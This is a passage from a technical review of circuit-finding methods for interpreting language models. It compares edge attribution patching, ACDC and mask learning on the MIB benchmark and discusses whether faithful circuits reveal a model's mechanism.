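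On IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits that leave out about 94% of the edges, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergences were almost the same, at 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for Edge Pruning. Accuracy was 75.9% for the hybrid, 77.2% for Edge Pruning and 69.8% for EAP, which took four seconds. The hybrid also kept four S-Inhibition Heads, while EAP alone lost some of these heads in small circuits. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to the heads' low individual scores, which they say result from the heads working with others.

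The experiment covers one task in one small model, and Gu and colleagues didn't tune the threshold. Tuning also can't fully remove a limit of the design, which is that Edge Pruning can keep a low-scoring edge only if the first stage hasn't already removed it. The first stage is most likely to remove redundant edges whose noising scores are near zero.

### Learning to search

Edge Pruning has to start from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trains one policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step, the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. It earns rewards for making the circuit smaller and loses them if faithfulness falls below a target. When it cuts several edges in one step, it rescores the remaining ones after each choice, which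 can prevent it from removing two edges that matter only together.

Attribution remains part of the method. EAP-IG first reduces the graph from about 32,000 edges to 3,000, and the policy receives each edge's score and rank as inputs. But between 30% and 50% of the edges in the policy's final circuits would not appear in a top-k circuit of the same size, and deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. Before any extra training on a new behaviour, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as top-k circuits of equal size on nine of the ten.

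Khadka also compared how many edges each method needs to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9, measured by KL divergence. The EAP-IG circuits in this comparison use greedy construction and logit-difference scores.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |
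| Simple syllogism | 108 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

EAP-IG's ranking was nearly as good as ACDC's search on Greater-Than but much worse on the other four behaviours. ACDC's advantage fits the argument about interactions, because ACDC tests each edge in the circuit that remains after earlier removals. But it also measures real effects, so this comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from testing edges in sequence and how much from accurate scores. ACDC needed roughly 3,400 to 20,000 forward passes per behaviour to find its smaller circuits.

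The policy took about 2,500 passes per behaviour, but training it took about 600,000, and adapting it to each new behaviour took another 40,000. Khadka concludes that it is not the best method for either circuit size or compute, and that its contribution is a search procedure that transfers to new behaviours. The shortlist also limits the policy. For induction, the copying of repeated patterns, the shortlist needed about 16,000 edges to contain a faithful circuit, so Khadka left that behaviour out.

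Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Its inputs include clean and corrupted activations and gradients, which are also used to compute EAP scores. They trained it on 25 small transformers whose circuits are known by construction and tested it on 16 others. The median AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version in which edges couldn't exchange information, so information about neighbouring edges helped a little.

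EAP-IG still had the highest median AUC in this test. The difference was clearer for small circuits. When each method could keep no more edges than the true circuit contains, the median share of correct edges was 53% for the graph network, 58% for EAP-IG, 60% for EAP and 71% for ACDC. The largest test graph had only 1,520 edges, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such artificial models.

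## How attribution compares with other circuit finders on benchmarks

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most circuit-finding studies use their own tasks, corrupted prompts and measure of faithfulness, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardize these. Its circuit track covers four tasks, and a second track tests methods that locate single concepts inside a model.

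The four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is already in the prompt (such as the colour of a box that the prompt describes as brown), and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Some models can't do some of the tasks (GPT-2 small answers 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly), so the results cover eleven model-task pairs.

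Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner. For IOI, a third name replaces the second mention of the subject. For arithmetic, the numbers change, and for the multiple-choice tasks, the options have a different order or different labels. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the leaderboard scores those methods on a private test set. In the private IOI prompts, all the names and objects are new.

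### CPR and CMD

A finder that ranks edges yields a whole series of circuits, one for each size. Mueller and colleagues therefore score the series instead of a single circuit. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The curve is drawn by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and joining the points with straight lines.

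If faithfulness never rises above 1, CPR and CMD add up to 1 and rank methods identically. They diverge when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, because its logit difference can then exceed the full model's. For example, if a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, it gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If a second method's circuits have a faithfulness of 2 up to half of the edges, which then falls linearly to 1 for the full model, it gets a CPR of 1.75 and a CMD of 0.75. The second method therefore ranks higher on CPR but lower on CMD. CPR suits researchers who want the parts that help with a task, while CMD suits those who want everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

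The benchmark also builds different circuits for the two metrics, ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. When both metrics are computed on the same series of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. The circuits that give EAP-IG a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma-2 therefore have a CMD of at least 2.20, although its published CMD for the same task is 0.04.

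Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges make up half of the range over which the area is computed, while circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the size that Hanna and colleagues were looking for, make up only 2%. If a method's circuits had zero faithfulness until they contained more than half of the edges, the method would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last straight segment of the curve rises from 0 to 1. Random rankings get almost exactly these scores.

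### Results of the original comparison

The table gives public-test scores averaged over the eleven pairs. The attribution methods use activations from the corrupted prompt, except in the row for mean ablation.

| Method | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 |
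| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Node attribution | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Random ranking | 0.72 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on both CPR and CMD, but its lead over plain EAP in CMD was tiny. Plain EAP came closer to the full model on two of Llama-3.1's tasks, multiple choice (0.09 against 0.14) and the harder science questions (0.18 against 0.22). Integrated gradients made a much bigger difference to CPR, which depends on getting the signs of the attribution scores right. The version that interpolates activations matched or beat the input version on most tasks, but had CMDs of 0.30 and 0.37 on Llama-3.1's two sets of science questions.

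Node scores did poorly partly because of how the benchmark measures circuit size. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron as the corresponding fraction of them, so a node circuit can't be as sparse as an edge circuit. Yet node attribution with integrated gradients had the highest CPR on multiple choice in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, at 1.71 and 1.87.

Ferrando and Voita's method, information flow routes, uses neither a corrupted prompt nor a gradient. It scores an edge by how much of the receiving node's input comes from the sender's output. Mueller and colleagues measure the input's size by adding up the absolute values of its entries, then subtract the sender's output and calculate how much the size shrinks. For example, if two senders output (3, 1) and (1, 1), the input is (4, 2) and its size is 6. Subtracting (3, 1) leaves (1, 1), so the size shrinks by 4. Subtracting (1,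 1) leaves (3, 1), so it shrinks by 2. The two edges get scores of ⅔ and ⅓.

These scores measure what a node receives, whether or not it affects the answer. That would explain why the method usually scored lower than attribution. On IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, it did worse than random. It did well on arithmetic, with a CPR of 0.89 compared with EAP's 0.55.

Mask learning was competitive where it could run. Uniform Gradient Sampling, the mask-learning method in the comparison, needed more memory on the larger models than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. On the three remaining model-task pairs, its CMD was 0.03 for IOI in both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, and 0.20 for multiple choice in Qwen-2.5. Its CPR for IOI was 0.97 and 0.98, as one would expect of a method trained to reproduce the model's behaviour rather than exceed it.

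### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness can't establish whether a circuit contains the right edges, because nobody knows the true circuit of a model like GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues therefore followed the earlier InterpBench project and added a fifth model, a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer, trained to solve IOI using a circuit its designers had specified in advance. A method's score is the AUC for distinguishing the circuit's edges from the others.

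The methods ranked differently here. EAP-IG on activations came first with 0.81, followed by EAP with mean ablation (0.78), Uniform Gradient Sampling (0.74) and ordinary EAP (0.73). EAP-IG on inputs, the best method on the natural models, scored 0.71, the same as information flow routes. Random rankings averaged 0.44. These scores come from a single small model with an artificial circuit, so the differences between the leading methods may mean little, but they provide no evidence that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the true edges.

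EAP-IG did better in Tan and colleagues' test on other small transformers with known circuits, where it had the highest median AUC.

### Exact patching against its own approximation

Patching every edge separately gives the exact effects that EAP estimates, so one would expect EAP to score no higher. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so their results for exact edge patching cover only three pairs and the model with the known circuit.

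| Method | IOI in GPT-2 (CMD) | IOI in Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Exact patching had the best CMD score for IOI in GPT-2, where it also had the highest CPR (2.30), but it had the worst CMD score everywhere else in the table. Its CMD scores on the private test set were nearly the same (0.01, 0.48 and 0.35), so an unlucky choice of test prompts does not explain the poor results. The CPR scores are less one-sided. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 1.21, well below EAP-IG's 1.63 but far above EAP's 0.26, which is no better than random.

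Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Exact patching also measures the effect of each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. They add that Uniform Gradient Sampling, which considers edges together, was not the top performer either.

The second explanation can't account for the whole pattern. EAP estimates the same single-edge effects, so it should also miss the effects of combinations, yet it beat exact patching three times out of four. The second explanation may help explain why exact patching lost to EAP-IG on inputs, which changes all the activations at once and can therefore score both heads when two are redundant.

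Having too few examples could well explain the results for Qwen-2.5. It explains the AUC of 0.28 less well, because noise tends to move an AUC towards 0.5, and 0.28 means that the ranking usually put the circuit's edges below the others. A signed ranking could produce such a value if many of the circuit's edges had negative effects, because it would put those edges at the bottom.

If sample size explains the result, gradients have a practical advantage unrelated to accuracy, because the same computing budget covers many more prompts. If the problem is with single-edge effects, then an edge's indirect effect is a questionable basis for ranking, however well gradients estimate it. In either case, EAP-IG's success on MIB is not evidence that its scores are close to the true patching effects. Running exact patching on as many examples as EAP uses would help separate the two explanations, at least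 in a small model.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran a competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. All three teams worked on parts of circuit finding other than scoring single edges.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods into ensembles, on the theory that different methods are biased towards different components. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' mask-learning method, and trains the masks for another 1,000 steps. Because a mask measures an edge's importance but not whether the edge helps or hurts, they take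 the score's sign either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of the metric with respect to the mask. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, in the *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper on edge selection, kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how edges are chosen from them. They used three techniques:

1. Bootstrapped sign filtering draws ten samples from the data with replacement and scores every edge on each. An edge stays only if the 95% confidence interval around its average score lies clearly on one side of zero.
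2. The positive-negative ratio reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute score. This prevents a small circuit from containing too many edges that work against the answer.
3. Integer programming replaces greedy construction, which can miss a strong edge behind weak ones. It looks for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score in which every node between input and output has an edge coming in and an edge going out.

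The gains were small and uneven. On the public test set, integer programming with the positive-negative ratio improved CMD on four of six pairs, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for IOI in GPT-2, and worsened it on the other two. Integer programming with sign filtering also improved CPR on four of six pairs. Sign filtering could worsen CMD; used alone, it raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285 on validation data for IOI in Qwen-2.5.

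Integer programming found circuits with much higher total attribution scores than the greedy procedure did, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that attribution scores differ from the true importance of edges. Interactions between edges may also explain the result.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from the embeddings to the logits. To measure one path, they change the first node's output and recompute the later nodes on the path one at a time, passing each resulting change only to the next node until it reaches the logits. There are too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. Each edge's score is the sum of the scores of all the paths that contain it.

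The search assumes that a complete path never matters more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when several continuations cancel each other out. On IOI in GPT-2, the search found 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges.

The next table gives private-test scores, as CPR / CMD, for three pairs that all the entries cover. The EAP-IG row comes from Mondorf and colleagues.

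| Method | IOI in GPT-2 | IOI in Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
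| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 and left the average CMD at 0.03. Most of the gain came from GPT-2. Path scoring did well in GPT-2 but badly in Qwen-2.5, which has twice as many layers and therefore many more paths. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search stopped before it found enough edges.

The ensembles and path scoring have no results for the other eight pairs. Improved edge selection has results for nine pairs, and its CMD on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.14 in the original comparison. Arad and colleagues note that results may be missing because of a shortage of memory or GPUs before the deadline, and that nobody compared running times. They conclude that no method is clearly best and that the choice depends on the metric.

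Scores from these papers may not be directly comparable. The findings paper compares the entries' private-test scores with baseline figures that match the original public-test results. Baseline scores also depend on how the circuit is built. For IOI in Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues' EAP-IG baseline, which builds the circuit greedily, has a CPR of 5.62, while the one in the original comparison, which took the top edges, has 3.20.

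### Challengers in 2026

EAP-IG is still a common default. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that also includes ACDC, mask learning and RelP, recommends starting with it. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which relies on the geometry of answer tokens, reports CPR and CMD comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) learns masks and compares the resulting circuits with ones found by hand in GPT-2 small. On IOI it beat the other methods tested, but on Greater-Than it trailed ACDC.

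The highest CPR scores come from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its attribution scores by training. On MIB+, an extended version of the benchmark, it scored between 4.0 and 8.3 on eight tasks. A CPR of 8 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits push towards the right answer eight times as strongly as the full model does, so their CMD must be at least 7. The method is very good at finding parts that push towards the answer, but these circuits do not reproduce the model's behavior.

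MIB's weighting of large circuits also hides EAP-IG's weakness at finding small ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to become faithful. Khadka's comparison of the two methods also favoured ACDC on all five behaviours. The original MIB tables do not include ACDC.

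### What a high score leaves open

MIB tests a circuit by giving every edge outside it its value from the corrupted prompt. EAP and EAP-IG normally use the same corrupted activations to compute their scores, so they search for circuits under the test's own conditions. Mueller and colleagues say this is the expected reason that corrupted activations beat mean ablation in their results. On the model with the known circuit, where the score involves no ablation, EAP did better with mean ablation (0.78) than with corrupted activations (0.73). The benchmark therefore can't show whether a highly ranked circuit would hold up under another kind of ablation or with a different corrupted prompt.

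Faithfulness also doesn't test whether the model depends on the circuit. A circuit with just one of two redundant heads has a faithfulness of 1, but corrupting that head in the full model changes nothing. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that MIB can automatically score completeness only for the model whose circuit is known. Checking that the model fails when a circuit is removed is not a sufficient test, since removing only part of the true circuit often causes failure.

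*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) adds two measures that address some of this. "Kill" is the share of task performance lost when the circuit itself is patched, which is 0 for the single redundant head. "Net" subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks, so a circuit can't score well just by containing general-purpose parts. The paper also summarises results on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, which gives small circuits more weight.

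Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of attention heads together and learns which sets have the largest effect. While it patches a set, it holds some of the later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate for the patch. On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it did better than EAP-IG and Matryoshka attribution on kill and net. They claim only that it does at least as well as exact patching of single heads. On MIB's public test set, the circuits from one run without tuning beat Matryoshka attribution's published circuits on kill, net and CMD.

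## Whether a faithful circuit reveals the mechanism

A researcher who presents a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small may be making up to three claims:

- **Location:** the model produces the behaviour in these parts, so damaging them should damage the behaviour.
- **Sufficiency:** the subgraph can do the task with everything outside it ablated.
- **Algorithm:** the parts carry out certain steps, such as detecting the repeated name and copying the other one, and this is how the full model finds the answer.

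Faithfulness tests only whether a circuit is sufficient. It doesn't establish that the model needs the circuit's components, or that the circuit describes the model better than another circuit would. A circuit with one of two redundant heads is sufficient, but the model can do without that head. In the toy model of Hadad and colleagues, one perfectly faithful circuit reads x₂ directly and another computes it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, so faithfulness can't distinguish between them.

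The argument for building circuits on attribution requires more than sufficiency. Its first premise, that a small subgraph produces the behaviour, is partly about where in the model the behaviour is computed, while its fifth, that a faithful circuit shows the mechanism, is about how the model computes it.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can list every circuit and check how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and then searched it in two steps:

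1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.
2. For each of the 85, they went through the neurons layer by layer and looked for logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to neurons that implement it. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each version, they looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps, including when they changed those steps' values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each version, so even interventions on the network's internal states didn't identify a single algorithm.

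The median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as each hidden layer grew from two to five neurons. These counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so matching it constrains an explanation far less than matching behaviour on a language task would. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were tiny too. Their results prove that the usual criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how many explanations a language model's behaviour has. Their experiments used no attribution scores, so this objection applies to every circuit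 finder.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether the lack of uniqueness matters. If the goal is only to predict or help control the network, several explanations can be equally useful, much as physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics. Identifying the algorithm requires stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit would not be enough, because sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

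### IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used the mask-learning method of Yu and colleagues, which is designed to find circuits that are complete as well as faithful. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

For IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, near the 50% expected from guessing. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

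They conclude that a task has many valid circuits, none of which is *the* mechanism. Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that the edges' contributions to the output add together. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of edges, so some subsets with little in common must have nearly the same sum. If the model prefers the right answer by a wide enough margin, these subsets all give that answer. The proof assumes that the model is approximately linear near the inputs in question.

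The small overlap may understate how much the two IOI circuits depend on the same parts. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the circuits share twice that many despite the penalty. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. Either the shared edges are crucial, or edges outside both circuits, which are set to zero when the second circuit is tested alone, disrupt the second circuit.

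Twenty penalised searches also point to a common core. All 20 circuits contained the same 11 edges, whereas random sets of that size would almost certainly share none. These 11 edges alone gave the right answer on over 90% of sentences, and three of them alone did so on 86.7%. Those three form a single path from the embeddings through the first MLP to the values of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and then to the logits.

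The three-edge circuit illustrates the difference between being sufficient for a task and using the full model's algorithm. Wang and colleagues identified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no information about the sentence, so it attends equally to every position. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once, which would favour the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, whereas the manual analysis found that the Name Mover Heads pick out the name that is not repeated and copy it.

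Chen and colleagues argue that even this core of three edges is dispensable. Removing any one of the edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they barred all three from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find good circuits after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. The split makes the task easier, because within each group the right answer is always the first name or always the second. A circuit could succeed there by position alone, so its success doesn't show that the core is dispensable for IOI as a whole.

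Other circuit finders also returned varying results for IOI:

- **ACDC** found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 were common to all.
- **EAP** selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.
- **Edge Pruning** gave fairly stable circuits when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. The least similar pair had an overlap of 34%. When it only had to get the task right, the lowest overlap was 6.4%.

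The Edge Pruning result resembles what Méloux and colleagues found when they trained networks on more gates. The more behaviour a circuit has to reproduce, the fewer alternatives there are. Non-uniqueness therefore affects real patching and mask learning as well as gradient scores, but stricter objectives can reduce it.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. The task is to copy a word that followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

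These circuits support the premise that a small subgraph produces the behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, they contained 2.8% of the edges on average. Every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits from its model left accuracy below 0.5%. The circuits could therefore reproduce the copying behaviour, and the behaviour depended on them.

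The edges varied a great deal from run to run. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, which could suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently. Three experiments count against this:

- The researchers started with the edges common to all conditions and added those found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others.
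- In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the strict common core.
- The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

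A negative result like this is informative only if the tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and edges found for one rule didn't help with the other.

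Chen and colleagues' evidence for competing mechanisms is mainly structural. Their circuits share few edges, and the edges are distributed differently across layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Circuits can differ because of noise in the search, because several small subgraphs capture the same computation, or because the model has redundant mechanisms. The paper argues that only targeted ablation of several circuits could establish the last of these.

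For practical work, it recommends running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which makes the edge list more stable with any finder. The problem extends beyond ACDC, since EAP-IG circuits for different bands also showed no consistent advantage, each on its own band.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers choose between circuits by their faithfulness, but the score depends partly on the test. Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that the choice of ablation changes faithfulness results. The score also depends on whether researchers ablate edges or whole components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the common core in Pythia-1.4B gained 85 percentage points in accuracy when the test preserved every outgoing edge of the components involved instead of only the selected edges. A good average score can also hide failures on individual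 prompts.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits in the right order. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on faithfulness, measured by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, and on held-out behaviour, usually the share of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the worse held-out behaviour.

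They first tested the faithfulness score without using a circuit finder. They took published circuits for four language tasks and known circuits in ten small artificial models, then replaced some of each circuit's parts with parts from outside it. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of these edited circuits on the language tasks. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit that scored better was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

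They then ran four circuit finders with 30 random seeds on every task. The table shows the results for the four language tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in held-out behaviour among misranked pairs, in percentage points. Edge-SP is a mask-learning method.

| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
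| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The resampling figures probably overstate the problem. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three different replacement prompts, so a loss of one percentage point corresponds to about three of 300 runs. Reversals that small can arise from chance differences between the validation and test prompts. Larger losses are harder to dismiss. In the experiment with edited circuits, the loss was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on language tasks under resampling, and in 10,607 of the 16,234 under zero ablation.

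The held-out score always uses resample ablation, so it isn't a neutral standard either. When faithfulness under zero ablation disagrees with it, part of the disagreement comes from using different kinds of ablation. That supports Miller and colleagues' warning, but doesn't show which of the two circuits is closer to the mechanism. Geng and colleagues accept that their criterion concerns behaviour and that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

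One proposed cause of misranking is context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and two circuits can respond differently to this change. In a test on 100 misranked pairs, restoring the original values of some excluded edges corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges, typically the edges into a single node, was enough.

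Context distortion is a plausible cause, but the 96% is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The search could try up to 50 random selections of edges for each pair, and needed only one that succeeded and also held on the test prompts. The restored values may also supply information that the circuit can't compute on its own, so Geng and colleagues don't propose the procedure as a new faithfulness score.

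This objection is to the test used to judge circuits, not to attribution. Better estimates of edge effects can't fix a test that scores the wrong circuit higher. ACDC and Edge-SP had the same problem, and so did the edited circuits that no finder had produced.

### Statistical tests and formal guarantees

One response is to test circuits more strictly. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Such tests check location and sufficiency separately, unlike a single faithfulness score. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published circuits don't pass strict tests of both. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found that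 even the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Statistical tests still rely on a sample of prompts and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead look for circuits with mathematical guarantees that cover whole ranges of values. They define two kinds of robustness:

- **Input robustness:** for every input within a set distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output differs from the full model's by at most δ. The excluded parts stay at fixed values.
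- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples, the difference stays within δ for every set of values that the excluded parts can take on a whole range of inputs.

Input robustness can be proved by joining a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ. For patching robustness, the full network receives a second input, and its activations on that input supply the values for the parts missing from the circuit. On image models, the guarantees held for the resulting circuits, while tiny changes made circuits found by sampling unfaithful.

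Within the range it covers, patching robustness addresses the objection that a circuit may work for only one choice of replacement values. Hadad and colleagues tested the approach on standard vision networks, not language models, and each proof can take a lot of compute. Their toy model also shows that a guarantee of agreement doesn't identify the algorithm.

### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can pass a test of location without revealing much about its task. If a model needs certain MLPs for every task, removing them will ruin performance on any of them. Li and Subramani therefore tested two more properties of the EAP-IG and RelP circuits they had built for six tasks in five models. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on different prompts for one task. It is specific if removing it hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

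Consistency was measured by counting how many of a prompt's top-scoring parts belonged to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured as the accuracy lost when the task's own circuit was removed, minus the accuracy lost when other tasks' circuits were removed.

| Circuit | Median share of a prompt's top parts that are in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
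|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

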